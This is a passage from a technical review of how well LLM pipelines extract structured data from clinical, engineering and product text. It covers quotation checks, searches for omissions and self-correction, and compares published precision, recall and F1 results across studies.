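They also compared the models' quotations with passages that human annotators had marked in the trial abstracts. GPT-4's quotations overlapped a marked passage 93% of the time, and GPT-3.5's did 84% of the time. The annotators had marked less than 3.7% of the text, so chance can't explain these rates. But the test is lenient because the annotators had marked interventions in general and any overlap counts, so a passage about one drug could count as evidence for another. GPT-4 was clearly quoting the right kind of passage, but the overlap score doesn't measure how often that passage supported the value.

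### When an omission search raises F1

Gero and colleagues ran the omission search and the pruning separately on two tasks, using the best model for each:

| Steps added to extraction | Medications: precision | Recall | F1 | ICD-10 codes: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.544 | 0.448 | 0.487 |
| omission search | 0.881 | 0.946 | 0.913 | 0.553 | 0.501 | 0.517 |
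| pruning | 0.949 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.557 | 0.451 | 0.504 |
| full pipeline | 0.942 | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.558 | 0.498 | 0.533 |

The omission search raised recall on both tasks, and pruning raised precision. On its own, the search lowered F1 for medications but raised it for codes.

The arithmetic is the reverse of the arithmetic for deletion. Let *C* again be the number of correct items among *M* returned, and *N* the number of true items in the source. If the search adds *a* items, of which *c* are correct, then:

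new F1 = 2(*C* + *c*) / (*M* + *N* + *a*)

This exceeds the old F1 when *c*/*a* is more than half the old F1. So the search must be more accurate to improve a strong extractor than a weak one.

For every 100 medications in the snippets, the published scores imply that the search added seven or eight names, of which about two were correct. That is roughly 24%, well below the limit of 46%. For every 100 ICD-10 codes, it added about eight, of which about five were correct, and 64% is far above the limit of 24%. (These counts are approximate, because the published scores are averages.)

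Searching for omissions probably helped more with codes than with medications because more codes remained to be found. GPT-3.5 had already extracted 93% of the medications from snippets a few hundred characters long, while GPT-4 had found only 45% of the codes in discharge summaries averaging 1,400 words. For long records like these, Gero and colleagues ran the search five times and continued until it found nothing new, so the larger gain also required more model calls.

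Pruning made the search for omissions worthwhile even for medications. The full pipeline had the same recall as plain extraction and slightly higher precision, which raised F1 from 0.929 to 0.935. Pruning alone raised F1 to 0.932, about half of the gain.

### VERGE's checks on positive and negative findings

*VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, September 2026) checks separately whether a quotation exists in the source text and whether it supports the extracted value. The system extracted any family history of colorectal cancer and six symptoms that can be early signs of the disease, such as rectal bleeding and weight loss, from the notes of patients under 50 at a Dallas health system. One clinician labelled 4,033 note-finding pairs and marked the finding as present in 702 of them. The main version of VERGE runs on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from 2024.

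The extractor answers "yes" or "no" for each finding and quotes the note to support every "yes". A verifier then checks the quotation in two ways. First, a program searches the note for it, trying an exact match, then a match that ignores case, spacing and quotation mark style, then looser measures of shared wording and similar meaning. The program grades the match from "strong" to "none".

Next, the language model judges what VERGE calls clinical validity. It reads the whole note and decides whether the quoted passage directly supports the finding for this patient and at the right time. VERGE keeps a "yes" only if the match is strong or moderate and the model approves it.

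A "no" answer has no quotation to check, so the verifier searches the note for the finding's name and its synonyms. It ignores denials such as "denies rectal bleeding", old or resolved problems, and passages that mention the finding without confirming it. If a remaining passage seems to affirm the finding, the "no" goes back for revision.

Another call to the model revises each rejected answer. A revised "yes" must include a quotation that matches the note, or the program changes it to "no". A revised "no" needs only an explanation of why the earlier evidence fell short. The loop runs for up to five rounds, and unresolved claims go to a person.

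Precision rose from 0.764 to 0.849, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.112). Recall went from 0.705 to 0.702, but the interval for the change includes zero (−0.018 to 0.013). F1 rose by 0.035 (0.020 to 0.051). Judging from the published scores, false positives fell from about 153 to 88, while true findings fell by about two.

| Finding | Precision | Recall | F1 | Labels corrected | Labels broken |
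|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 0.79 → 0.84 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 21 | 9 |
| Rectal bleeding | 0.80 → 0.94 | 0.75 → 0.79 | 0.78 → 0.86 | 20 | 1 |
| Rectal pain | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.78 → 0.78 | 0.59 → 0.71 | 43 | 8 |
| Diarrhoea | 0.94 → 0.91 | 0.76 → 0.75 | 0.84 → 0.82 | 2 | 7 |
| Constipation | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.72 | 0.83 → 0.81 | 4 | 5 |
| Weight loss | 0.89 → 0.87 | 0.72 → 0.70 | 0.79 → 0.78 | 1 | 3 |
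| Family history | 0.42 → 1.00 | 0.28 → 0.17 | 0.33 → 0.29 | 7 | 2 |

In total, VERGE corrected 98 labels and introduced 35 errors. Of the corrections, 43 were for rectal pain, because more than half of the extractor's positive answers for it were wrong. For diarrhoea, constipation and weight loss, where precision was already about 0.9, VERGE corrected 7 labels and introduced 15 errors, and F1 fell slightly for all three. As with yes-or-no checks, a checker that helps a weak extractor can harm a strong one. The family history result is weak evidence because there were only 18 true cases.

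Hooman and colleagues also ran medspaCy with ConText, an older kind of system that matches medical terms and uses rules to handle negation and context. Without a language model, it had almost the same precision as VERGE, at 0.846, but its recall was 0.613. VERGE found about 60 more of the 702 true findings. The rules are worth trying first for anyone who mainly wants to avoid false positives.

### A genuine quotation for the wrong claim

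The most useful result in the VERGE study is its breakdown of what the verifier rejected. It flagged 367 of the 4,033 claims, and 222 of those failed on clinical validity. Far fewer had problems with grounding: 46 had a weak match, 13 had no evidence, and 8 had evidence that the program couldn't find in the note. (One claim can have several problems, so the categories overlap.)

In one case, the extractor answered "yes" for abdominal pain and cited a passage saying that the patient had recently started passing bright red blood after a hard bowel movement. The quotation passed the text match because it was accurate and came from the right patient's note, but it describes rectal bleeding, not abdominal pain. The judge rejected the claim because the passage didn't directly support it, and the next call changed the answer to "no", which agreed with the clinician's label.

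A small model flagged the 222 failures, and not all of them were real errors. VERGE settled 226 of the 367 flagged claims without changing the label. Still, other studies point to the same problem.

*Beyond fabrication* (2026) compared numbers in papers written by AI research agents with the files the agents had produced. Human labelers marked 53 numbers as unsupported. Of these, 47 were real values from the wrong experiment, metric, run or statistic, and only 6 were missing from the files. After adjusting for how the study sampled the numbers, values from the wrong source made up 81% of the unsupported numbers. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57 for the overhead of a quantum circuit, but the matching 1.57 in the agent's files was a running time in seconds, so a check that only searched for the number would have missed the error.

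The same thing happened in an engineering task with much stronger extraction. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus to extract 76 fields from Chinese test records. The records limit the satellite's response to 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity) but give no threshold for aborting the test. Qwen-plus entered 65 g as the abort threshold in all five versions of the input.

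Asking for quotations removed this error in three versions. In the other two, the program approved the value because the quoted sentence contained "65 g". A rule for this one field, requiring the quotation to mention aborting, then caught the error. Such rules can work well, but someone has to anticipate the confusion. Wu and colleagues finalised theirs after looking at the models' errors, so the rules would probably do less well on new records.

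*A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (Wang, 2026) describes a collection of 5.5 million facts about plants and animals, nearly all with a supporting quotation. Wang checked 100 of them, excluding safety-related traits, and judged that the quotation supported the value every time. The sample is small enough that the true rate of support could still be as low as 96%. The sources were also unusually easy, because each was a short encyclopaedia entry about a single species, written by another LLM. A hospital note that covers a patient's relatives, past illnesses and suspected diagnoses offers many more ways to attach a real passage to the wrong field.

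To catch the colon cancer error in the invented clinical note, the checker needs to see the field's definition and the surrounding text. The full sentence, "Father died of colon cancer at 61", shows that the cancer was the father's, but if the model quotes only "colon cancer", the quotation still matches the note and leaves out that evidence.

### Where quotation matching rejects correct values

Matching can also delete correct data. Across ten runs, Wu and colleagues' quotation checks removed 61 fields, 53 of which were correct. In the run with the lowest recall, 0.893, all 20 removed fields were correct. The models had mostly extracted the right value but given an abbreviated or incomplete quotation. Precision after the checks was at least 0.995 in every run, so the lost recall might be acceptable where a wrong value is dangerous. But most of the removed fields were correct because the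 extraction had been nearly perfect before the checks.

#### Paraphrase

The simplest problem is that models don't always copy exactly. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked 14 models to answer clinical questions from medical guidelines and support each claim with a verbatim quotation. Claude Opus 5 copied 99.5% of its quotations character for character. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so for 44.8%, and a further 24% matched once the program ignored differences in case, symbols and formatting. Copying errors are a minor issue with a strong current model, but a strict match would discard more than half of Haiku's quotations.

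Searching the source for a quotation can fail even when the model copied it correctly. Wang's pipeline rejected 9.46% of candidate values because the quotation wasn't an exact match for any part of the source. A later check of the stored quotations found only 90.12% of them in the text. Wang says this was because the database put a backslash before each quotation mark, which broke the match, and because some quotations came from a separate field that the check didn't search.

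A looser match recovers some of these cases. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) accepts a quotation if its edit distance from a passage is at most 15% of the quotation's length, with a maximum of ten tokens. Edit distance is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other.

This tolerance is dangerous in medical text. Suppose a note says "the scan shows no evidence of liver fibrosis" and the model quotes it as "the scan shows evidence of liver fibrosis". If each word counts as a token, the quotation has seven tokens and differs from the source by one, or about 14%, so it passes even though the missing word reverses the meaning. It is safer to use the loose match only to locate the passage, then replace the model's version with the exact source text before judging whether it supports the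 value.

#### Computed and converted values

Some correct values don't appear in the source, such as the reformatted date in the clinical note. ICD codes are a more extreme case, since the model has to convert a written diagnosis into a code. The program can match the quotation against the source, but it needs another way to confirm that the value follows from the quotation.

Asking for quotations can introduce errors. One version of the satellite records gave accelerations in metres per second squared, while the schema required g. Qwen-plus converted the units correctly in ordinary extraction. When it also had to quote the source, it copied four of the numbers without converting them, so a limit of 65 g became 637.7 g. The program caught these errors by comparing the units in the quotation with those in the extracted value.

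Code is better suited to converting units than the model. The model can quote the original number and unit, and a program can then convert them. Rounding needs some care, because 637.7 metres per second squared converts to 65.005 g. In Wu and colleagues' final system, a converted value keeps only the precision of its source, which restores 65 g. The same approach works for totals, ages and durations, provided the model quotes every number used in the calculation.

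#### Facts spread over several passages

A single continuous quotation may not contain the whole fact, since a note might name a drug in one paragraph and change its dose in another. Models sometimes respond by joining text from different places. *TimeStampEval* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-5, asked for the last three sentences of a speaker's passage, returned text stitched together from separate parts of it. An exact search for the whole quotation failed, even though every piece was genuine.

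Wu and colleagues handle this by allowing an ellipsis, provided that each fragment appears verbatim in the source and the fragments are in the right order. This keeps correct values from being rejected because their quotations were shortened, but an ellipsis can leave out words that change the meaning. In the invented clinical note, "Woman, 58 … colon cancer" meets both conditions but makes the father's illness look like the patient's. Two separate quotations, each a full sentence, would be harder to misread.

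Quotations may also cover only part of a claim. In the study of medical guidelines, 98.0% of Claude Opus 5's claims had a verbatim quotation, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In one example, Claude recommended 81 mg of aspirin daily from the 12th week of pregnancy. The quotation confirmed the dose and the purpose but didn't mention the 12th week.

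When another model searched the guideline sections that Claude had read, the share of fully supported claims rose to 85.1%. Most of the missing support was therefore in the source, and a checker that deleted every claim with an incomplete quotation would have discarded a lot of good information. Zhang and colleagues found that telling models to quote support for every point helped most of them, though a gap remained.

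These were whole sentences in answers to questions, so the gap is probably smaller for a single extracted field. A row that combines a drug, a dose and a start date is more like those sentences. Asking for a separate quotation for each column would show which part lacks support, and the checker could then blank an unsupported start date without losing the drug.

### Searching for what the record leaves out

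Matching every quotation to the source text can't show that a record is complete. Wu and colleagues demonstrated this by deleting one of the test axes from an extracted list. The remaining entries were correct and their quotations still matched, so the list passed the quotation check. Only a comparison with another model's extraction revealed the missing axis.

The obvious remedy for omissions is to ask the model what is missing. Gero and colleagues' omission search does this, as does *post-graph-rag* (2026), a system that extracts entities and relations to build a database. After the first pass, *post-graph-rag* shows the model its earlier extractions and asks only for what it missed. Each of these "gleaning" passes adds one model call per chunk of text. *Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Schema-Constrained Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) uses a second call to remove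 unsupported items and add missing ones, but only if the transcript clearly supports the additions.

Models are much worse at finding omissions than at spotting wrong entries. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, lists of acceptable answers to a vocabulary task. Some lists contained two wrong entries, and others lacked two correct ones. The model caught 70.6% of the wrong entries but restored only 10.0% of the missing ones. It also proposed about one addition per list when nothing was missing. A 72B model narrowed the gap only by suggesting large numbers of unsupported additions.

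Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found a similar gap in clinical notes. They took notes that agreed with a transcript of the consultation, then removed one fact from some copies and added or altered one in others. A GPT-family model scored each flawed note and its original separately. Across eight prompt designs, it scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one was missing. These figures count ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Two of the designs gave similar results with a Gemini-family model.

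Telling the model to look for missing information mostly made it flag more notes, whether or not they had omissions. With a simple yes-or-no prompt, the model flagged 9.6% of the notes with omissions and 8.9% of the intact ones. Adding the instruction raised those rates to 40.3% and 31.8%. Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question about omissions gives the model nothing to examine, because a missing fact leaves no text in the note.

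The search for omissions becomes a series of ordinary checks if the model first lists the facts in the transcript, then checks whether each one appears in the note. A pipeline with separate calls for these steps detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the intact ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure detected 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%, at about a tenth of the cost per note. But this prompt did little better than guessing when the model had no room to reason before answering.

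This is a clear improvement, but the better method still missed more than 60% of the notes with omissions. Both methods also failed when the note mentioned the removed fact elsewhere. This failure may matter less for extraction, because a program usually needs the value in one particular field.

A schema already lists some of what the checker should look for, such as the metformin dose, which has its own field. Missing allergies are harder to find because the schema can't specify how many there should be. For the invented note, the model could first list every substance mentioned, which gives metformin and penicillin, and then decide whether the note reports a reaction to each. The checker could then examine the missing penicillin allergy.

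Specific questions don't guarantee a good result, however. VERGE asks about seven fixed findings and searches the note again after every "no", yet recall rose only for rectal bleeding, from 0.75 to 0.79, or about four more cases. The extractor had missed about 207 of the 702 true findings. The search flagged 189 negative answers as possible misses, which Hooman and colleagues present as evidence that VERGE recovers what the extractor overlooked. If most of these had been real recoveries, recall would have risen sharply.

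Many of the 189 passages may have mentioned a symptom without showing that the patient had it. The revision rules may also have blocked some correct changes to "yes", since a new "yes" needs a matching quotation and a "no" doesn't. Hooman and colleagues reviewed a set of missed findings and noticed that, after rejecting a bad quotation, VERGE sometimes answered "no" without searching the rest of the note for a better one.

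## Asking the model to correct its own extraction

In self-correction, the model receives the source text and its own record, and returns a corrected record. This is meant to fix mistakes and fill omissions in one step, whereas a checker that only deletes values can't supply the right ones, and a search for omissions leaves existing mistakes in place. For the invented clinical note, a perfect revision would drop the father's colon cancer, change the 500 mg dose to null, add the penicillin allergy and reformat the date, but the model could also change "type 2 diabetes", which was right.

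### Self-Refine

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, popularised this approach with a loop that uses one model and three prompts:

1. Draft: the model produces a first output.
2. Feedback: the model reads its draft and writes down what is wrong with it. Examples in the prompt show feedback that names a specific fault and a specific fix.
3. Revision: the model rewrites the draft using the feedback.

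The model repeats the feedback and revision steps up to four times, or stops earlier if it judges that the output needs no more work. With GPT-4, scores rose on all seven test tasks:

| Task | Measure | GPT-4 alone | With Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue response | preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Sentiment reversal | preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Acronym generation | preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
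| Code readability | well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Constrained generation | required concepts used | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Code optimisation | programs made faster | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Mathematics | problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Most of these tasks have many good answers, so a second draft can improve on the first in many ways. An extracted field usually has one right answer, so the closest comparison is mathematics, where the gain was only 0.2 points. For 94% of the maths answers, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside signal showed the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

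Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions from code optimisation and mathematics. Most failed because the model's feedback on its own output was wrong. The feedback proposed an unsuitable fix in 61% of cases and misidentified the error's location in 33%. In the remaining 6%, the model misapplied good feedback.

### Gains that come from the prompt

Some of Self-Refine's success came from giving the model clearer instructions for feedback than for drafting. In the constrained generation task, the model has to write sentences that use 20 to 30 given concepts. The original drafting prompt didn't make clear that every concept was required, whereas the feedback prompt instructed the model to find the missing ones.

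Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, moved that requirement into the draft prompt and repeated the test with GPT-3.5. With the original draft prompt, the model used 53.0% of the concepts, and Self-Refine raised this to 61.1%. With the clearer prompt, the first draft used 81.8%. Applying Self-Refine to these drafts lowered the score to 75.1% and took seven model calls instead of one.

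The same mistake is easy to make in extraction. If the extraction prompt asks for "diagnoses" and the review prompt adds that relatives' illnesses don't count, the revised record will probably be better, but the improvement will come from the added definition, which could have gone into the first prompt.

Hsu, Abou Baker and Handmann (2026), in *Enhancing Generative Information Extraction with Two-step Validation*, included a control that measures this kind of effect. They asked open-weight models to correct a draft extraction of product data written by a smaller, specially trained model. In the control, the draft was empty, but the correction prompt still beat the ordinary extraction prompt in 9 of 14 comparisons. Llama 3.1 8B, for instance, scored an F1 of 54.2% with the extraction prompt, 58.9% when "correcting" an empty draft and 61.5% when correcting a real one. About two thirds of that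 model's apparent gain from correction therefore came from the change of prompt.

*The Calibration Floor* (2026) argues that much apparent self-correction is format repair, and that capable models improve the content little beyond that. If the second call turns broken JSON into valid JSON, the score can jump even though no extracted value has improved.

### A fairer test on product titles

Brinkmann and Bizer (2025), in *Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Product Attribute Value Extraction*, gave both prompts the same information. They used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o to extract attributes from online product titles. From the title of a vitamin A supplement, for example, the model had to return the brand, supplement type, dosage ("25,000 IU") and net content ("250"). It could answer "n/a" if the title didn't give a value.

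The test used two datasets, OA-Mine (491 test products with 2,451 labelled values) and AE-110k (524 products with 1,482 values). In the correction step, GPT-4o received the product title and its own first extraction, and was told to check the values and return a correct record. The correction prompt repeated any definitions or solved examples from the first prompt. Unlike Self-Refine, this method has no separate written feedback.

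The table shows F1 in percent and the average number of tokens per product, before and after self-correction. Demonstrations are solved examples in the prompt.

| Extraction method | OA-Mine: F1 | Tokens | AE-110k: F1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 68.8 → 69.3 | 181 → 467 | 63.6 → 63.8 | 196 → 503 |
| Attribute definitions | 72.2 → 72.5 | 601 → 1,305 | 76.3 → 77.2 | 577 → 1,285 |
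| Ten demonstrations | 78.6 → 78.5 | 1,315 → 2,751 | 83.9 → 83.7 | 1,351 → 2,815 |
| Demonstrations and definitions | 79.3 → 78.7 | 1,760 → 3,589 | 85.3 → 84.9 | 1,727 → 3,585 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-4o | 83.2 → 82.9 | 172 → 449 | 85.1 → 85.2 | 177 → 457 |

Self-correction made almost no difference. The ten changes range from −0.6 to +0.9 points and average 0.04. Brinkmann and Bizer ran paired t-tests at the 99% confidence level and found no significant effect with the basic prompts, with demonstrations or after fine-tuning.

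Each score is the average of three runs at temperature zero, the setting that makes a model's output least random. Repeating the runs measures how much GPT-4o's output varies on the same titles, but not how much the result would change with different products. The tests could therefore have missed a small effect, though probably not one large enough to justify the cost.

With the basic prompt, self-correction used 2.6 times as many tokens, because the second call repeats the title and instructions and adds the first record. Token counts are only a rough guide to price, since providers charge different rates for input and output.

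### What GPT-4o changed

F1 barely changed, but GPT-4o did revise its answers. With the basic prompt on OA-Mine, it revised 165 values. Of these, 19% (about 31) went from wrong to right, 16% (about 26) went from right to wrong, and 64% (about 106) went from one wrong value to another. On AE-110k it revised 423 values, 90% of which were wrong both before and after.

Brinkmann and Bizer give an example of each outcome:

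| Outcome | First value | Revised value |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 11.3 Oz Boxes | 11.3 Oz |
| Corruption | 1 Unit | n/a |
| Still wrong | Soda/Detergent | Laundry Soda |

The corruption in this table is a deletion. None of the three initial values was fabricated, because each took its wording from the title. In these cases, the task was to determine where a value begins and ends, or whether it belonged in the field.

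The paper states that corruptions outnumbered improvements across the different prompts, and it attributes slight losses in F1 to this. But for the basic prompt on OA-Mine, it reports more improvements (19%) than corruptions (16%), and F1 rose slightly. The statement may still hold for the prompts with demonstrations, where F1 fell, but the paper doesn't give those counts.

GPT-4o also revised different values depending on the prompt. Its changes with the basic prompt and with demonstrations overlapped by only 13 on OA-Mine and 25 on AE-110k. Brinkmann and Bizer suggest that the model revises values when it is undecided between two candidates. This seems plausible, because if it were recognising errors, we might expect it to return to the same difficult titles more often.

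Telling a model which of its answers are wrong doesn't guarantee that it will correct them either. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) gave five models this information without revealing the right answers. Accuracy was 1.1 points higher than with ordinary self-reflection for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points higher for GPT-4o, but most of the models corrected the flagged answers less often than a baseline that reshuffled answers.

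Some of the "still wrong" values may be usable, since Brinkmann and Bizer required an exact match with the annotation. In *Beyond Exact Match*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) scored product attributes extracted by GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash with both exact and looser matching. The looser rule, which accepts "Fiji" for "Fiji Natural Artesian Water", raised F1 by 12.1 and 10.9 points. It accepted 23.2% of the answers that had failed the exact match. They call these answers semantically correct, which goes a little too far, because text overlap can't show that the extra words belong in the field. Still, the scoring rule made a much larger difference here than self-correction did in Brinkmann and Bizer's study.

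### When one round of correction helps

Counting repairs and corruptions gives a simple rule for a single round:

change in accuracy = (error rate × repair rate) − (correct rate × corruption rate)

The repair rate is the share of wrong values that the revision corrects, and the corruption rate is the share of right values that it makes wrong. Correction helps only if the repair rate times the number of wrong values is larger than the corruption rate times the number of right values.

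Suppose an extractor fills 1,000 fields and gets 700 right. A revision that corrects 20% of the wrong values and corrupts 5% of the right ones fixes 60 and breaks 35, raising accuracy from 70% to 72.5%. If the extractor had gotten 950 right, the same revision would fix 10 and break about 48, lowering accuracy from 95% to about 91%. At that corruption rate, it would have to correct 95% of the 50 errors to break even.

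Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows that the rule is an exact accounting identity and expresses the limit as a ratio of the repair rate to the corruption rate. For self-correction to raise accuracy, this ratio must exceed 3 when the model starts at 75% accuracy and 19 when it starts at 95%. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) hypothesizes that the repair rate may also fall as models improve, because the errors that remain are harder to fix.

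The rule fits Brinkmann and Bizer's results reasonably well. If we treat F1 as a rough measure of accuracy and assume that the 165 changes came from one run, GPT-4o repaired about 4% of its wrong values on OA-Mine and corrupted about 1.6% of its right ones. The ratio of these rates, 2.6, is slightly above the 2.2 needed to break even. At the same rates, the fine-tuned model would lose about 0.6 points, and it lost 0.3. Self-correction raised F1 in all four comparisons where the prompt was basic or added only definitions, and lowered it in all four where the prompt included demonstrations and the first extraction was better. The changes are too small for this pattern to prove much.

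A strong model can still benefit from revising its answers if it rarely damages correct ones. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested newer models on logic, reasoning and word games. On a set of open-ended reasoning questions, revision repaired 1.8% of all Gemini 3 Pro's answers and corrupted 0.4%, raising its accuracy by 1.4 points from 80.9%. On the same benchmark's multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired 12.75% of all its answers and corrupted 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.0% to 34.5%.

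The largest gains came on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check. Revision removed an average of 66% of the errors and corrupted at most 2.1% of answers. Some parts of extraction resemble these puzzles. For example, a model can compare "3 March 2027" with the required date format, but it has no such test for whether an annotator wanted "60" or "60 Capsules". Stav and colleagues compared revision with a single answer, so their results don't show whether using the same amount of computation differently would have worked as well.

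Even closely related models can differ in how well they correct their own answers. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when a simulator's errors invalidate a recommendation. When each model was asked to review its choices, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 errors and introduced 10, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. These counts are easy to collect on a labelled sample, and a developer needs them because a small net gain can hide many new errors.

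For extraction, the rule doesn't distinguish between a missing value and a false one. Suppose a note gives a dose of 850 mg and the extractor returns 500. Changing 500 to null still leaves the field wrong, so it doesn't count as an improvement under the rule. But a blank is much less likely to mislead a doctor than a false dose.

### Better uses of the same tokens

Brinkmann and Bizer also tested other ways to improve extraction. They gave GPT-4o definitions of the attributes, which it had written itself from five sample values per attribute, taken from labelled training products. For demonstrations, they used the ten labelled products most similar to the one in question. For majority voting, also called self-consistency, they ran the prompt with demonstrations three times, shuffled the order of the attributes each time and kept the most common value. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on the labelled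 products, 715 for OA-Mine and 785 for AE-110k.

This table gives the gain in F1 points and the extra tokens per product for each addition, calculated from the published averages:

| Starting point | Addition | OA-Mine: gain | Extra tokens | AE-110k: gain | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | self-correction | 0.5 | 286 | 0.2 | 307 |
| Basic prompt | definitions | 3.4 | 420 | 12.7 | 381 |
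| Basic prompt | ten demonstrations | 9.8 | 1,134 | 20.3 | 1,155 |
| Basic prompt | fine-tuning | 14.4 | −9 | 21.5 | −19 |
| Ten demonstrations | self-correction | −0.1 | 1,436 | −0.2 | 1,464 |
| Ten demonstrations | majority vote of three | 0.7 | 2,630 | 0.2 | 2,702 |
| Ten demonstrations | definitions | 0.7 | 445 | 1.4 | 376 |

Definitions used slightly more tokens than self-correction and helped far more. Demonstrations gave a larger gain but used about seven times as many tokens as the basic prompt. Fine-tuning was the most accurate method on OA-Mine and practically tied for first on AE-110k. It also had the shortest prompts, because they didn't need to include examples.

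Training itself uses between 394,000 and 431,000 tokens. Brinkmann and Bizer estimated that, at OpenAI's prices in early 2025, fine-tuning became cheaper than demonstrations after 6,666 products. A company with a large catalogue would pass that point quickly, but someone processing 200 reports would not reach it.

The comparison isn't entirely even, because definitions, demonstrations and fine-tuning all use labelled data. That may be why they work. As with BioRED's relation labels, an example can show the annotators' conventions, such as recording a bottle of 60 capsules as "60", which the model can't learn by rereading the title.

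Voting adds no outside information either, and its gains weren't significant. GPT-4o gave nearly the same values in all three runs, so voting could change little.

#### Rewriting the definitions

New information didn't always help. Brinkmann and Bizer also tried to improve the attribute definitions by showing GPT-4o its mistakes. They ran the extraction prompt on five labelled products from each category and compared the results with the annotations. For each attribute with an error, they gave GPT-4o the current definition and the wrong and right values, and had it write a new definition. They did this three times, using up to 15 products per category.

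One rewrite dealt with the capsule problem. The original definition of net content allowed amounts in various units, and the new one specified a plain number for capsules and softgels. This rule is sensible and also gives the right answer for the vitamin A supplement.

Overall, the rewritten definitions didn't help. On OA-Mine, F1 went from 72.2% to 71.8% without demonstrations and from 79.3% to 79.0% with them. On AE-110k, it went from 76.3% to 74.4% without demonstrations and from 85.3% to 85.5% with them. None of these changes was significant. The prompts without demonstrations became about three times as long, and the rewriting used between 270,000 and 389,000 tokens per dataset and prompt.

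Brinkmann and Bizer blame overfitting, meaning the definitions became too closely tailored to the few products GPT-4o had seen. On OA-Mine, 97% of the rewritten definitions were longer. GPT-4o added sample values in 65% of the rewrites and explicitly excluded some values in 31%. Overfitting is a reasonable explanation with so few products, but they didn't test it directly by comparing scores on those products with scores on new ones.

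#### How far the advantage of definitions extends

Definitions matter less when the field names are clear. Dwivedi and Soni extracted only brand, colour, size and material, and adding definitions raised exact-match F1 by about one point or less. Three demonstrations raised F1 by 6.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 0.1 for GPT-4o-mini. They used the same demonstrations for every product, whereas Brinkmann and Bizer picked ten similar ones for each product.

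In *EviStreams* (September 2026), which extracts data for medical systematic reviews, more detailed field instructions improved F1 in 40 of 51 comparisons. The median gain was only 0.014, but on one form about oral cancer tests, removing the hints, rules and examples lowered Claude's score from 0.724 to 0.247. It therefore makes sense to write careful definitions for ambiguous fields before paying for a second call on every record.

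### Newer models and longer documents

Brinkmann and Bizer's study is limited to one model from 2024 and to short product titles, in which a model is unlikely to overlook anything. A second pass might be more useful for a hospital record in which the first pass missed a paragraph.

The study also reports F1 rather than a fabrication rate. Its scoring method records when GPT-4o returned a value for an attribute that the annotators had left empty, so the rate could have been calculated. Self-correction may have removed some invented values while introducing other errors, and the published scores would not show this.

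The closest newer test is in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-SYNUR 2026* (Karim and Uzuner, 2026), which describes the transcript system mentioned earlier, whose second call removes unsupported items and adds missing ones. Karim and Uzuner used GPT-5.2 on 199 synthetic nursing transcripts averaging 192 words, with a schema of 193 possible observations. The second call received the same schema and the same retrieved examples as the first.

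| GPT-5.2 setup | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema only | 81.97 | 73.17 | 77.32 |
| With retrieved examples | 78.59 | 82.03 | 80.27 |
| With retrieved examples and second call | 78.62 | 82.18 | 80.36 |

Retrieved examples raised F1 by 2.95 points, and the second call raised it by 0.09. Judging from the published scores, the second call added about four correct observations to roughly 2,230 and left the number of wrong ones at about 608. It could not have fixed some of those errors. In 159 cases the content may have been right, but an identifier was "03" in the reference data and "3" in the system's output.

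The retrieved examples also added about 170 wrong observations along with about 240 correct ones, so precision fell, which the F1 score obscures. If false entries are the main concern, the prompt without examples was better, and the second call did not remove the extra errors. Karim and Uzuner report, for instance, that their final system returned a secondary diagnosis 61 times, although the annotators had marked only three.

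Evidence from longer documents is weaker. *LexChronos* (2026) extracts timelines of events from Indian court judgments. When Llama 3.2 3B criticised and revised its own timelines for up to ten rounds, F1 rose from 0.839 to 0.852, almost entirely because precision improved. But this version of F1 measures similarity of meaning, so a timeline with one false date could still score well. *Behavioral Controllability of Agentic Models for Information Extraction* (2026) found that an agent that reflected on its work returned slightly more records, but the study had no complete set of correct answers to check them against.

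*Extracting OPQRST in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models with Reasoning* (2025) found a much larger benefit. Adding a self-verification step raised F1 from 0.86 to 0.94, though only for one field, the onset of the patient's symptom. The original prompt and its solved examples included this step, so the model verified its answer before giving it. That is closer to better reasoning during extraction than to correcting a finished record.

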